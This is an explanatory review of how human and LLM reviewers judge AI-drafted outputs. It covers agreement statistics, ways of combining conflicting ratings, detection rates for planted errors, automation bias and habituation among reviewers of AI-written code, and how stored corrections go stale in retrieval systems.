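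*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, the study of cancer papers mentioned earlier, reports 92% consensus but defines consensus as at least two of three experts giving the same answer.

The real experts did better than chance, but the 92% is weak evidence of agreement because random answers can produce almost the same figure. If three experts ignored the papers and answered at random, each picking the first of three options 70% of the time, the second 20% and the third 10%, all three would give different answers only 6 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 8.4% of the time. At least two would therefore give the same answer on 91.6% of the questions, even though alpha would be about 0.

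The alpha of 0.34 is misleading in a different way because, for unordered categories, alpha counts a mismatch between "uncertain" and "supported" as heavily as one between "refuted" and "supported". Experts directly contradicted each other on only 4 of 336 questions, with one thinking the findings supported the virus as a cause of cancer and another thinking they refuted it. Reading the conflicting answers can show how serious a low alpha is.

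The researchers also dropped one type of question, which let experts tick several explanations for a verdict. Experts had ticked opposites, such as "appropriate methodology" and "inappropriate methodology", and the models had trouble with the format too, so the format was probably at fault.

### Error, ambiguity and principled disagreement

Suppose two of the shop's employees disagree about a draft that refuses a return. One may not know about the December rule, in which case her judgment is an error. The case may be ambiguous, because the customer didn't say whether the headphones are faulty and each employee assumed something different. Or both may know that the return is three days late but disagree about whether the shop should accept it anyway, which is a principled disagreement. The shop can correct an error by telling the employee about the rule and resolve an ambiguity by asking the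 customer, but a principled disagreement requires a policy decision.

Some disagreement between reviewers is error, and one way to detect it is to show reviewers their own reasons again. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and gave a reason for each label, then later checked whether their own and their colleagues' reasons made sense. Agreement (alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after annotators had checked their own labels, and to 0.69 after their colleagues had checked them too. Some of this rise is automatic, because removing rejected labels leaves less to disagree about. The self-check is the better test for error, because someone who rejects her own earlier reason has probably made a mistake, while someone whose colleagues reject it may only hold a minority view.

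One can test whether ambiguity caused a disagreement by giving reviewers the missing fact and seeing whether they converge. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found indirect evidence that this would reduce disagreement. They analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians on chatbots' answers to health questions. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Because they marked 77% of criteria as met, chance alone would produce disagreement about 35% of the time, so their chance-corrected agreement was a little under 0.4.

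Other physicians had separately marked which questions lacked context or were ambiguously worded, and which involved real medical uncertainty. Missing context or unclear wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. Medical uncertainty made no difference, perhaps because physicians can agree that an answer should state the uncertainty. But missing context and unclear wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would remain even if the questions were complete and clear.

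Disagreement among both people and LLMs on the same item is another sign that the item is ambiguous. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that LLMs disagree with people, and with each other, mostly on texts that also divide people. In such cases, the text or the instructions are more likely to be at fault than any one reader.

**Principled disagreement** should appear as a stable pattern that the reviewer can defend. Borgohain and Mariathas use three terms that help in looking for such a pattern. Level noise means one reviewer is stricter than another on all cases. Pattern noise means reviewers respond differently to particular cases, and occasion noise means the same reviewer would judge the same case differently on another day. A company can find level noise by comparing reviewers' averages, but it can separate the other two only by giving reviewers some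 cases a second time.

In their data, physician identity explained just 2.4% of the variation in judgments. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Almost no physician resembled Expert C, probably in part because a yes-or-no criterion gives reviewers less room to apply a personal scale.

Disagreement can also cluster in a single category. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists labelled 50 cases for a benchmark about cancer treatment advice. One matched all of the benchmark's labels and the other matched 34, for a kappa of 0.553. The second oncologist chose the benchmark's label in 19 of the 20 "unsupported" cases but in only 1 of the 10 "insufficient information" cases. The researchers suggest that one oncologist may have applied the written definitions strictly while the other went by preferred clinical practice.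 The obvious next step is for the second oncologist to review those ten cases again with the definition in hand. This would show whether the definition was unclear, in which case the oncologist would change the labels, or whether the oncologist disagrees with it on principle.

Reviewers' accounts of their standards are useful but incomplete. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model predict the scores that nine experts gave to business proposals. They edited the model using each expert's professional background, then added the criteria the expert claimed to use. Adding the criteria made predictions worse for seven of the nine. Lin and colleagues suggest that much of the experts' judgment is tacit. However, the experts had described their criteria after scoring, and a small model may have made poor use of the extra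 text. In a separate test, putting a few of the expert's scored examples in the prompt improved predictions for all nine. It therefore makes sense to ask reviewers about particular decisions and keep both the decisions and the reasons.

With enough labels, a company could also test for this statistically. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a method for checking whether reviewers behave as if there is one shared answer or as if each has a stable answer of their own. Combining labels makes sense in the first case, but in the second it makes more sense to model reviewers individually or keep the full range of labels.

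### What to do with conflicting judgments

Averaging ratings can hide disagreement between reviewers. Suppose three employees rate a draft reply that refuses a late return. One gives it 5 because the policy is clear, another gives it 1 because the shop should keep a good customer, and the third gives it 3 because they would refuse but offer store credit. The average is 3, which matches the third employee's view, but the shop would also record a 3 if all three thought the draft mediocre. Without the third employee, the average would still be 3, even though neither of the other two would give that rating. A model that learns to aim for this average might produce vague refusals that satisfy neither side.

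Averaging works well when the differences are random. If one reviewer's ratings have reliability r, the average of k reviewers has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.20 and 15 reviewers, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.79. That is how Kiuchi and colleagues could report 0.79 to 0.84 for averaged ratings on the four measures where a single expert reached only 0.20 to 0.26. Each session actually had 8 to 10 raters, and with nine the formula gives about 0.69 to 0.76. A high value means that another panel of similar experts would produce similar averages, not that anyone would defend the average as a standard, and Kiuchi and colleagues decline to treat theirs as error-free. Few companies could get even nine experts to rate every reply.

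**Majority vote.** Voting also suits random errors. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. But if two of the three don't know about the December rule, the vote confirms the wrong refusal. Voting on a rubric can also contradict the reviewers who filled it in. Suppose a draft is acceptable only if it is both accurate and fair:

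| | Accurate? | Fair? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the shop counts votes on each criterion, the draft passes, although two of the three reviewers would reject it.

Written corrections can be combined without a vote. In the study of cancer papers, the experts' long answers mostly made different but compatible points. Combining them kept a limitation that only one expert had noticed, which a vote would have thrown out.

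In adjudication, reviewers discuss a case until they agree, or a senior colleague decides. This is the quickest way to correct errors, because someone in the room will probably know about the December rule. Jafari and colleagues doubt that it would have helped their psychiatrists, because long discussion might produce conformity and adjudication assumes that a correct answer exists. As Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." Jafari and colleagues add that one expert would have to abandon a clinical philosophy.

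The objection is strong if the aim is to discover the best reply, but weaker if a company only needs a rule. Expert A could still believe explicit disclaimers are unnecessary while applying a policy that requires them, much as clinicians follow hospital protocols they would have written differently.

A single designated expert, Husain's "principal expert", gives the company a consistent standard at low cost but doesn't show how unusual that standard is. A chatbot developer who had hired only Expert C would have concluded that nearly every reply did badly on boundaries, while one who had hired only Expert A would have seen no problem. Having a second expert independently grade a sample would reveal such a difference.

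Two standards make sense when the difference between reviewers depends on the case. A shop, for example, could treat business customers differently from consumers. Jafari and colleagues suggest that a crisis line could give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach fits emergencies. They also recommend asking experts to state their approach before rating, so that the company knows which standard each rating reflects. Choosing a standard is harder for a general-purpose chatbot, because there is no sure way to tell whether the next user is curious or in danger.

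A company can escalate disputed cases to a person, but it first has to recognise them. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to use simple features, such as the length and wording of the text, to predict which cases would divide physicians. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, their best model of this kind picked out the disputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Disagreement among LLMs may be a better signal. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), models from three providers labelled 825 utterances that experts had already labelled. The more the models disagreed, the less accurate their majority answer was. Models from the same provider differed much less from one another, so a company would need to mix providers.

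Models can agree with each other without agreeing with people, though, as with the Indian-language ratings. In *LitReview Arena*, two LLM judges agreed at a rate above 0.7 on every measure, including those on which they matched the experts poorly. The shop therefore can't treat a case as safe to automate just because the models agree on it.

### One policy, several opinions

The shop eventually has to answer the customer, and two people who return the same headphones equally late should get the same answer. That answer shouldn't depend on whether a message resembles one the lenient employee once handled. Staff also need a rule they can explain, and a manager can't revise a rule that exists only as a mixture of several people's habits. Bang and colleagues found that contradictory corrections can also make the system worse.

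The argument for keeping disagreement visible is that a single label hides a trade-off. Jafari and colleagues point out that averaging ratings determines which mistakes a system will make and who will bear them, without anyone choosing this. Strict disclaimers may drive away people who have little other support, while loose ones may lead people to rely on a chatbot when they need a clinician. If the company stores only the combined score, nobody can later see that its experts disagreed.

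A company can apply one rule and still keep a record of where reviewers disagreed. In a shop, for example, the manager responsible for returns decides what the assistant should do, and the shop keeps each employee's rating and reason with that decision. The shop needs a second reviewer only for a sample of cases, chosen at random so that easy ones are included. If employees keep disagreeing about returns that are a few days late, the manager can read their reasons and decide whether to introduce a grace period.

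## Do reviewers catch errors, and does their scrutiny last?

Comparing two reviewers can show whether they apply the same standard, but both may approve a draft that neither read closely. When the shop's support employee sends a draft unchanged, she may have checked it and found it correct. She may also have missed a mistake, skimmed the draft because the last 30 were fine, or seen a flaw she thought too small to fix.

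### What an unedited draft proves

Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain an error, and the employee reviewing them edits a draft only when she notices an error. If she catches 30 of the errors, she sends 970 drafts unedited and 70 of those are wrong, so her review lowers the error rate among the drafts she accepts only from 10% to 7.2%. If she catches 90, she sends 910 drafts unedited, and 10 of those (1.1%) are wrong. The less careful review produces the higher acceptance rate, 97% compared with 91%.

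Acceptance is still some evidence of a draft's quality. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to compare AI-drafted replies, and found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 in the 1,438 they discarded. Clinicians evidently chose better drafts, but some of those they used still contained errors. A few kinds of error were slightly more common in the used drafts. For example, failure to escalate a case that needed urgent care was 1.1 percentage points more common, but that is a difference of only one or two messages and may be chance.

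A draft counted as "used" can also contribute little text to the final reply. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting started 58% of their 919 replies from a draft, but only 43% of those replies kept more than a tenth of its text. A draft can also go unused without being rejected. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that a New York health system generated drafts for every patient message, although 80% of the messages never got a reply.

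### How many errors reviewers catch

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that sensible reliance on a tool depends on how often people accept its correct outputs and how often they catch its incorrect ones. Measuring the second rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong, which an edit log doesn't record, so researchers plant errors.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, collected published results for clinicians:

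| Reviewers and task | Result |
|---|---|
| Physicians reviewing drafted patient messages with planted errors | Caught a quarter to a third, both of omissions and of factual errors |
| Clinicians reading a text beside its source document | Found 50.4% of omissions |
| Twelve radiologists looking for missing words | Found 42% to 92%, with a mean of 61.8% |
| Two physicians deciding whether a clinical note contained an error | Right about 69% and 81% of notes |

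The tasks differ too much to compare directly. A missing word often breaks a sentence, so it is easier to notice than a missing fact. The lowest figure comes from the task closest to what the shop's employee does.

Omissions are a special problem because nothing in a draft shows what is missing. Williams gives the example of a legal brief that omits a controlling court decision, which a lawyer can find only by redoing the research. In the planted-error study, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people may not be unusually bad at catching them. LLM judges were much worse at omissions than at other errors when Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs on pairs of clinical notes that differed in one fact. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing, where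 guessing would give 50%. Audits of AI-written clinical notes have found that omissions make up 54% to 86% of all errors, so an LLM judge is a weak backup for a reviewer who misses them.

Some studies of oversight are more encouraging. In a randomized trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of a model's responses. The researchers found that cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified its hallucinations, and that the two together made fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% can't include hallucinations the cardiologists missed. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes made by speech recognition.

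In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the passage, and the least experienced one left it in. The drafts also omitted six items, but when the same physicians wrote notes by hand, they left out the matching item in 21 of 36 notes. An item that an auditor counts as omitted is therefore not always one a professional would have included.

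### When the system is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

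When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%.

Correct suggestions may have raised the radiologists' accuracy to 80%, so that figure isn't their accuracy without help. A study of 223 health professionals did measure accuracy without AI advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong advice pushed their accuracy significantly below that baseline, while correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds). It also reports that people defer to AI more when an answer is harder to check, and that showing them the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help and sometimes increases their trust in wrong advice.

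These experiments used diagnostic suggestions rather than drafts, and few companies would deploy a system that was wrong 30% of the time. But the shop's assistant will earn trust the same way, through weeks of good replies. If it makes errors much less often than the system in the experiment, the employee will also have fewer reminders to look for them.

Clinicians surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported verifying 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had seen errors checked more. Some may have skimmed safe passages to concentrate on risky ones, but the survey results don't show whether they did this or were complacent. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 41% of those using AI note-takers said they correct nearly all their notes, while 16% said they correct a tenth or fewer.

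Clinicians did not usually rubber-stamp AI drafts when hospitals first tried them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those they used. These early pilots used older models, so they can't show what happens once most drafts are good enough to send.

### Four hundred reviewers of AI-written code

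Habituation is a decline in scrutiny after repeated exposure to mostly acceptable outputs. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for it in public software projects, where people review AI agents' code submissions before the code becomes part of the program. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 such submissions, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. They divided each person's reviews, in order, into tenths (deciles).

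| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of such comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

In the remaining reviews, people commented without giving a verdict. The first and last tenths are the extremes of an uneven trend, so the difference between halves better shows its size. Approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of people's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% didn't change.

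The approval rate for AI-written code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. In the same projects, the rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient towards all code.

The median time between a submission and its review also grew, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes the time the code spent waiting. Yu and colleagues suggest that growing backlogs lengthened the wait while people spent less time reading, though they did not measure reading time.

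### Habituation or justified trust?

The rise in approvals would be justified if the agents' code had improved. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality, and all four of the main agents were updated during the period. They still favor habituation as the explanation, mainly because comments fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most (a correlation of −0.56). They reason that reviewers with justified trust would have approved more code but inspected it as closely as before.

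That inference is weak because the number of comments doesn't measure how carefully reviewers read. A careful reviewer finds less to comment on when the code is good. Reviewers who approve a submission presumably also write fewer comments than those who withhold a verdict, so a rise in approvals would lower the comment count, whatever caused the rise.

Their better argument is that approval rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the date. If better agents were the whole explanation, approvals should have risen over time for newcomers and veterans alike. But each reviewer's experience also grows with time, and half of the reviewers supplied 17 reviews or fewer, which is little data for separating the two. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them. The code they saw would then have improved with their experience, and their growing trust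 would have been justified.

People who reviewed several agents became more approving of Copilot, Codex and Devin by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. This suggests a change in the reviewers, or in how they used agents, rather than an improvement in one product. But when the researchers analyzed each agent separately across all repeat reviewers, only the rise for Copilot was clearly distinguishable from zero.

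In *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (September 2026), Yu, Liu and Zhang tested whether habituation was visible in the language of the same reviewers' comments. They expected later comments to be more repetitive and less specific. They measured variety of vocabulary, information per word, references to particular pieces of code, and whether a comment called for action. None of the four declined, and the average comment stayed about 17.5 words long. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but their comments were apparently as substantial as before. This pattern is at least as consistent with better code as with habituation, although the comments may be too short to reveal a small change.

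The follow-up did find a shift when a language model represented each comment's meaning numerically. Reviewers' early and late comments were further apart than random halves of their comments (0.444 against 0.330). The researchers propose using this distance to monitor habituation, but this seems premature. Comments on the same piece of code are similar and close together in time, so reviewers' early and late comments would differ even if their way of reviewing stayed the same. A classifier built on such distances did only slightly better than one that labeled everything "late".

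Less checking can also be the right response to a better system. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) sets out when a full check is worth its cost. In its example, checking every line takes 27 minutes and an error that gets through costs 10 hours, or 600 minutes. The full check pays when

error rate × 600 > 27

so the error rate has to exceed 4.5%. If a thorough check of a refund reply took the shop's employee 3 minutes and a wrong reply cost the shop an hour, the threshold would be 5%. Below that, she could reasonably skim.

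A reviewer has to know the current error rate, but skimming hides it. If she stops looking up the returns policy, she finds fewer wrong refusals, and the assistant seems to be improving. In *Counting the Bandages*, the experimenters told the true rate to the reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was checking a smaller model's drafts. It checked more as the stated error rate rose, though not in the exact way the theory predicted. When it could look up only one line, it caught 32% of planted errors, compared with the 15% expected from a line chosen at random. A partial check can therefore catch a good share of errors if the reviewer knows where to look. On a favorable reading, clinicians who verify 70% of their drafts are choosing the ones most likely to contain errors.

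The code reviewers plausibly became somewhat less careful as they got used to AI-written code, given how readily radiologists followed wrong suggestions. But the data show only that they approved more of this code over time. Showing that their scrutiny declined would require evidence that they caught fewer planted errors later than comparable ones earlier, or that the code they approved later had more defects. The projects were also public, and many reviewers on such projects answer to no employer. A company's reviewers may have stronger reasons to be careful, but also tighter deadlines.

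### Fatigue and self-consistency

A reviewer's scrutiny can change within a morning or over months. Reviewer drift is any change over time in how the same reviewer judges comparable outputs. It can result from fatigue, habit or revised standards, and criteria drift is one of its causes.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning, so false alarms rose from about 17% to 28% of those cases. A tired reviewer may flag more rather than approve more, and a company that watches only for rising approval would miss this kind of drift.

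Standard attention checks can also miss a decline in accuracy during a session. Mou and colleagues studied annotators who had sorted small photographs into categories such as "cat" and "truck". Nine had passed the dataset's attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session. They were a small minority, so the result doesn't show that the checks usually fail.

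In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) found that people agreed much less when they labeled the same item at different times. Three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language that all three speak natively.

| Time between the first and last student's label | Tweets | Kappa |
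|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

(This version of kappa treats every label as equally likely by chance, so it isn't directly comparable with Cohen's.)

Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute the pattern to shared context, since people who work at the same time have similar energy and a similar sense of borderline cases. But there are other explanations. The students labeled the early batches close together and the last one more than 20 days apart on average, so the effect of the time gap is hard to separate from other changes between March and May, including their exams. The 0.98 agreement is also suspiciously high for a task on which they often disagreed about whether a tweet was negative or neutral. According to the paper, they worked independently, but for 901 tweets all three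 students entered their labels within a minute of each other, so they were probably moving through the list together and may have talked.

Two of the three students produced longer runs of the same label in later batches, which the researchers take as a sign of labeling on autopilot. The students also labeled faster over time, but speed was not a useful warning because they spent about as long on tweets they agreed about as on those they didn't.

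All these figures compare different people, so they can't show whether any one student's standard changed. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, reports on one expert who read three Sumerian myths three times each, with five weeks to ten months between readings. The expert divided the text into segments each time and gave each one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The divisions were fairly consistent, with a kappa of 0.47 to 0.73 depending on the myth, but the labels were less consistent, at 0.17 to 0.29, even though the expert had designed them.

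Many of the labels changed because, in two of the myths, the expert often kept the same sequence of labels but began each one a step earlier or later than before. Only one person did this interpretive task, which had no right answer and no written definitions, so the low figures probably don't carry over to a refund policy. But the difference between the two layers may matter for the shop's records. Its employee could mark the same sentence as faulty in March and in June, yet file the fault under "tone" the first time and "policy" the second. Complaint counts by category would then show a trend caused by the change in filing.

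### Sending cases to whoever is more likely to be right

If a reviewer's accuracy changes during the day, a system could take that into account when it decides which cases to send her. Mou and colleagues extend an existing approach called learning to defer, in which a model either decides a case itself or hands it to an expert. Their rule sends case x to the reviewer at time t if

P(reviewer is right about x at time t) ≥ P(model's best answer to x is right)

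Suppose the shop's model has an 85% chance of being right about a certain kind of return. The employee is right about 92% of these cases in the morning and 80% in the late afternoon. The rule sends her the morning cases and leaves the afternoon ones to the model. With equal numbers of each, accuracy is (92 + 85) / 2 = 88.5%, compared with 86% if she decides them all and 85% if the model does.

The system has to learn these chances. Mou and colleagues train a network on how an expert's accuracy typically changes over time, then let it adjust to the expert's results on recent cases. The system can observe those results only for cases that it sent to the expert and that someone later verified. If it stops sending an expert cases in the afternoon, it can't detect that she has recovered after a break.

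In their main tests, the researchers simulated the reviewers. For the small photographs, they generated answers that followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators. For the annotator whose accuracy fell most sharply, the system was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% for a version that ignored time. The gains for the other two were about 2 points and 1 point. The researchers also replayed the three annotators' real answers and found similar gains, though with only 200 answers per annotator, the smallest gain could be due to chance. In a test with chest X-rays, they exaggerated the simulated radiologist's fatigue so that differences between methods would show.

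Withholding all feedback about recent cases reduced performance on the photographs by at most 0.36 points. Nearly all of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern, so a company whose reviewers reliably tire at 4 p.m. might get most of that benefit by scheduling reviews better.

For the shop, the larger problem is the assistant's confidence, on the other side of the inequality. An assistant that has never seen the December rule may be 97% confident that a 40-day-old order is too late. If the system treats that confidence as the chance of being right, it won't send the case to the one person who knows about the rule. The inequality also counts all mistakes equally and requires a verifiable right answer, which a fair exception to the returns policy may not have. Mou and colleagues add that companies could use records of reviewers' accuracy to monitor workers, and that taking cases away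 from people reduces oversight just when the model might be wrong.

### Checking the reviewers

A company can check a reviewer's consistency by showing her some of her old cases again without her earlier verdicts. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* recommends that a sole expert relabel a random 10% of samples a week later, and treats disagreement between the two sets of labels as a sign of an unstable rubric. It could equally be a sign of a tired or careless reviewer. The guide also suggests labeling only 30 to 50 samples, so she would relabel three to five, far too few to tell which. The Sumerian readings show that repeats can measure inconsistency, but repeating cases doesn't reduce it.

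**Seeded errors** are the most direct test of a reviewer's scrutiny, because the company knows what the reviewer should have caught. The planted-error studies above measured detection but did not test whether occasional seeding keeps people alert. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the employee's catch rate from 60% to 40%, the shop would need roughly 100 planted errors in each period it compares. It would also have to plant omissions as well as wrong facts, and stop any errors she missed from reaching a customer.

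In their first paper, Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers, auditing long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their own approval trends beside later defects, but they tested none of these measures. Rotation would limit each reviewer's exposure to a system but would lose what experienced reviewers learn about its typical mistakes. A long run of approvals may not indicate carelessness. If 95% of drafts deserve approval, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve a given set of 20 in a row 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The shop would learn more by having a colleague recheck a random sample of approved drafts without knowing the first verdict.

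Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that people label each batch within a set period and that organisers watch for long runs of one label. They haven't tried either measure in a new project. If conversation among the labellers caused some of the high agreement, a shared schedule would partly reproduce that effect.

One remedy for missed omissions has been tested, but so far only on LLM judges. Fox and colleagues had a system list the facts established in a consultation, then check the clinical note for each one. It detected 24.6% of notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. The best ordinary judge detected 8.3% and wrongly flagged 6.5%. On notes from commercial products, the list method detected 51.7% of notes with verified omissions, but its false alarm rate rose to 22.4%. The shop could give its employee a similar list for each refund reply, with the order date,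 the limit that applies and who pays for postage. This seems promising because she would no longer have to notice an omission unprompted, but Fox and colleagues didn't test the method on people.

Reviewers probably catch fewer errors when an LLM writes the labels and reasons first and they only correct them, because they are then verifying a suggestion, as the radiologists were. This is a common way to save reviewers' time, and Chrome for Developers suggests it because verifying is faster.

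### Rules that require human review

A model rule from New York's state courts, which judges may adopt, requires people who file AI-assisted documents to "carefully review" them, and their signature certifies that they did. Williams argues that such rules substitute a process for evidence, because nobody has measured how often lawyers catch errors in AI-drafted filings.

The EU's AI Act is more specific about the weakness of human review, naming automation bias in Article 14, on human oversight. Providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them stay aware of this bias. This is a modest requirement, since a reviewer who knows about the bias can still follow a wrong suggestion, and Article 14 doesn't set a share of errors that reviewers must catch. The shop's returns assistant probably isn't high-risk, but a system that screens job applicants is. A 2026 amendment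 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

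## Why do feedback loops get worse over time?

Even if the shop's employee checked every draft carefully, the assistant could still get worse. Her corrections can go out of date, the LLM judge that grades the replies can change, and training on her approvals can reward mistakes she can't notice. Selective feedback and habituation make these problems harder to detect.

### Corrections that go out of date

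Suppose the shop's staff add 100 corrections a month, and each correction has a 5% chance of becoming obsolete in any later month. If nobody removes any, the number still valid after n months is

100 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹) = 2,000 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

| Months | Corrections added | Still valid | Share stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,200 | 919 | 23% |
| 24 | 2,400 | 1,416 | 41% |
| 36 | 3,600 | 1,684 | 53% |
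| 60 | 6,000 | 1,908 | 68% |

After two years, about 41% of the 2,400 corrections are stale, although every one was right when an employee wrote it. The number of valid corrections cannot exceed 2,000, because at that point 100 would expire each month, as many as the staff add.

The 5% is only an illustration. Hazoom and colleagues acknowledge that entries may become stale but leave the problem outside the scope of their paper. The claim that stale corrections build up in companies is therefore an inference from how these systems work. The share of stale entries also differs from the share of wrong answers, because a stale entry does no harm until the assistant retrieves it.

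An expiry date is the simplest remedy. If the shop deleted every correction after 12 months, it would never store more than 1,200, and 23% of those would be stale. But 54 of the 100 corrections it deleted each month would still be right. Automatic deletion makes sense for a rule with a known end, like the December extension. For other corrections, the date should prompt someone to check whether they still apply.

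That person has to be named in advance, which is one reason Hazoom and colleagues give each entry a designated owner. With yearly checks, the work also grows, because every entry that passes comes back a year later. The owners would review 100 entries a month in the second year and eventually about 218 a month, which is more than the number of new entries added each month. The shop could reduce the work by starting with the entries that the assistant uses most.

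Limiting an entry's scope can also help. Hazoom and colleagues argue that an entry restricted to "portal v8.2" becomes irrelevant to other questions once a newer version replaces it. This works if the question mentions a version, but a user who just asks why an analyst can't reset a password may still get the old rule. Even naming the version may not be enough. In an example from *VersionRAG* (2025), someone asks about a function in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a system for running JavaScript, and a standard search also returns similar passages from versions 14.21.3 and 16.20.2. Storing the version as a separate field and filtering on it is probably safer than relying on the search to match a number in the text.

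### When old and new entries conflict

Next year the shop might set the December limit at 45 days, and an employee would add a new correction beside the old one. When a customer asks how long she has to return a December order, the search has no basis for ranking either one higher, because both are about December returns.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often search returns outdated information, using real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. On 468 test questions, an ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time. Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but the old versions remained in the results a model would read.

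To find out how much harm they do there, Murshed compared two systems that returned the same first result for every question, and that result was current 98.9% of the time. One system had kept the old versions, which appeared lower in the list, while the other had removed them. Two models then answered from the top five results:

| Share of correct answers | Qwen2.5 (14 billion parameters) | GLM-4.6 |
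|---|---|---|
| Old versions kept, no dates shown | 32.7% | 68.4% |
| Old versions removed, no dates shown | 98.3% | 97.9% |
| Old versions kept, dates shown | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| Old versions removed, dates shown | 98.3% | 97.2% |

Without dates, the leftover versions lowered one model's accuracy by 66 points and the other's by 30. A company that tested only whether its search ranked the right entry first would have seen no difference between the two systems. Stronger models may be less easily confused, but without a date even a very good model would have to guess which of two plausible limits was current.

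Showing dates is easy and largely solved the problem here, but it works only if the dates are right and the search finds the newer entry. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a set of test questions about a company's internal documents, includes cases in which one document supersedes another. If the search returns only the older document, the system will present outdated information as fact, and showing the date may not help.

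The facts in Murshed's test were also easier to handle than a shop's rules. Each fact had only one correct value at any time, and the test excluded statements that declare an earlier statement wrong, as reviewers' corrections often do.

Software that automatically cleans up old entries can fail. Murshed tried several existing methods on 150 of the facts. Graphiti, a memory system that developers already use, correctly marked 157 of 179 superseded facts as invalid, but its default search ignored the marks. When Murshed made the search use them, the share of correct answers rose from 59% to 89%. Another method, ERASE, asks a model whether each stored fact near a new one is still accurate. With the smaller model, it deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement hadn't mentioned, and for 13% of the questions the search results contained no version of the fact. These failures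 are a good reason to mark entries as superseded and let an owner decide what to delete.

**New information can make a stored correction wrong without mentioning it.** Suppose a correction tells customers to print a return label from a courier's website, and the shop later announces that it has changed couriers. The correction is now wrong, although the announcement doesn't mention labels. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) tested models on 400 such cases from everyday life. In one, a user says that he cycles to work, mentions a broken leg months later, and then asks for help planning his commute. The best existing model tested gave satisfactory answers to only 55.2% of the questions. Models often found the newer information but didn't act on it, and they tended to accept questions that assumed the old situation still held.

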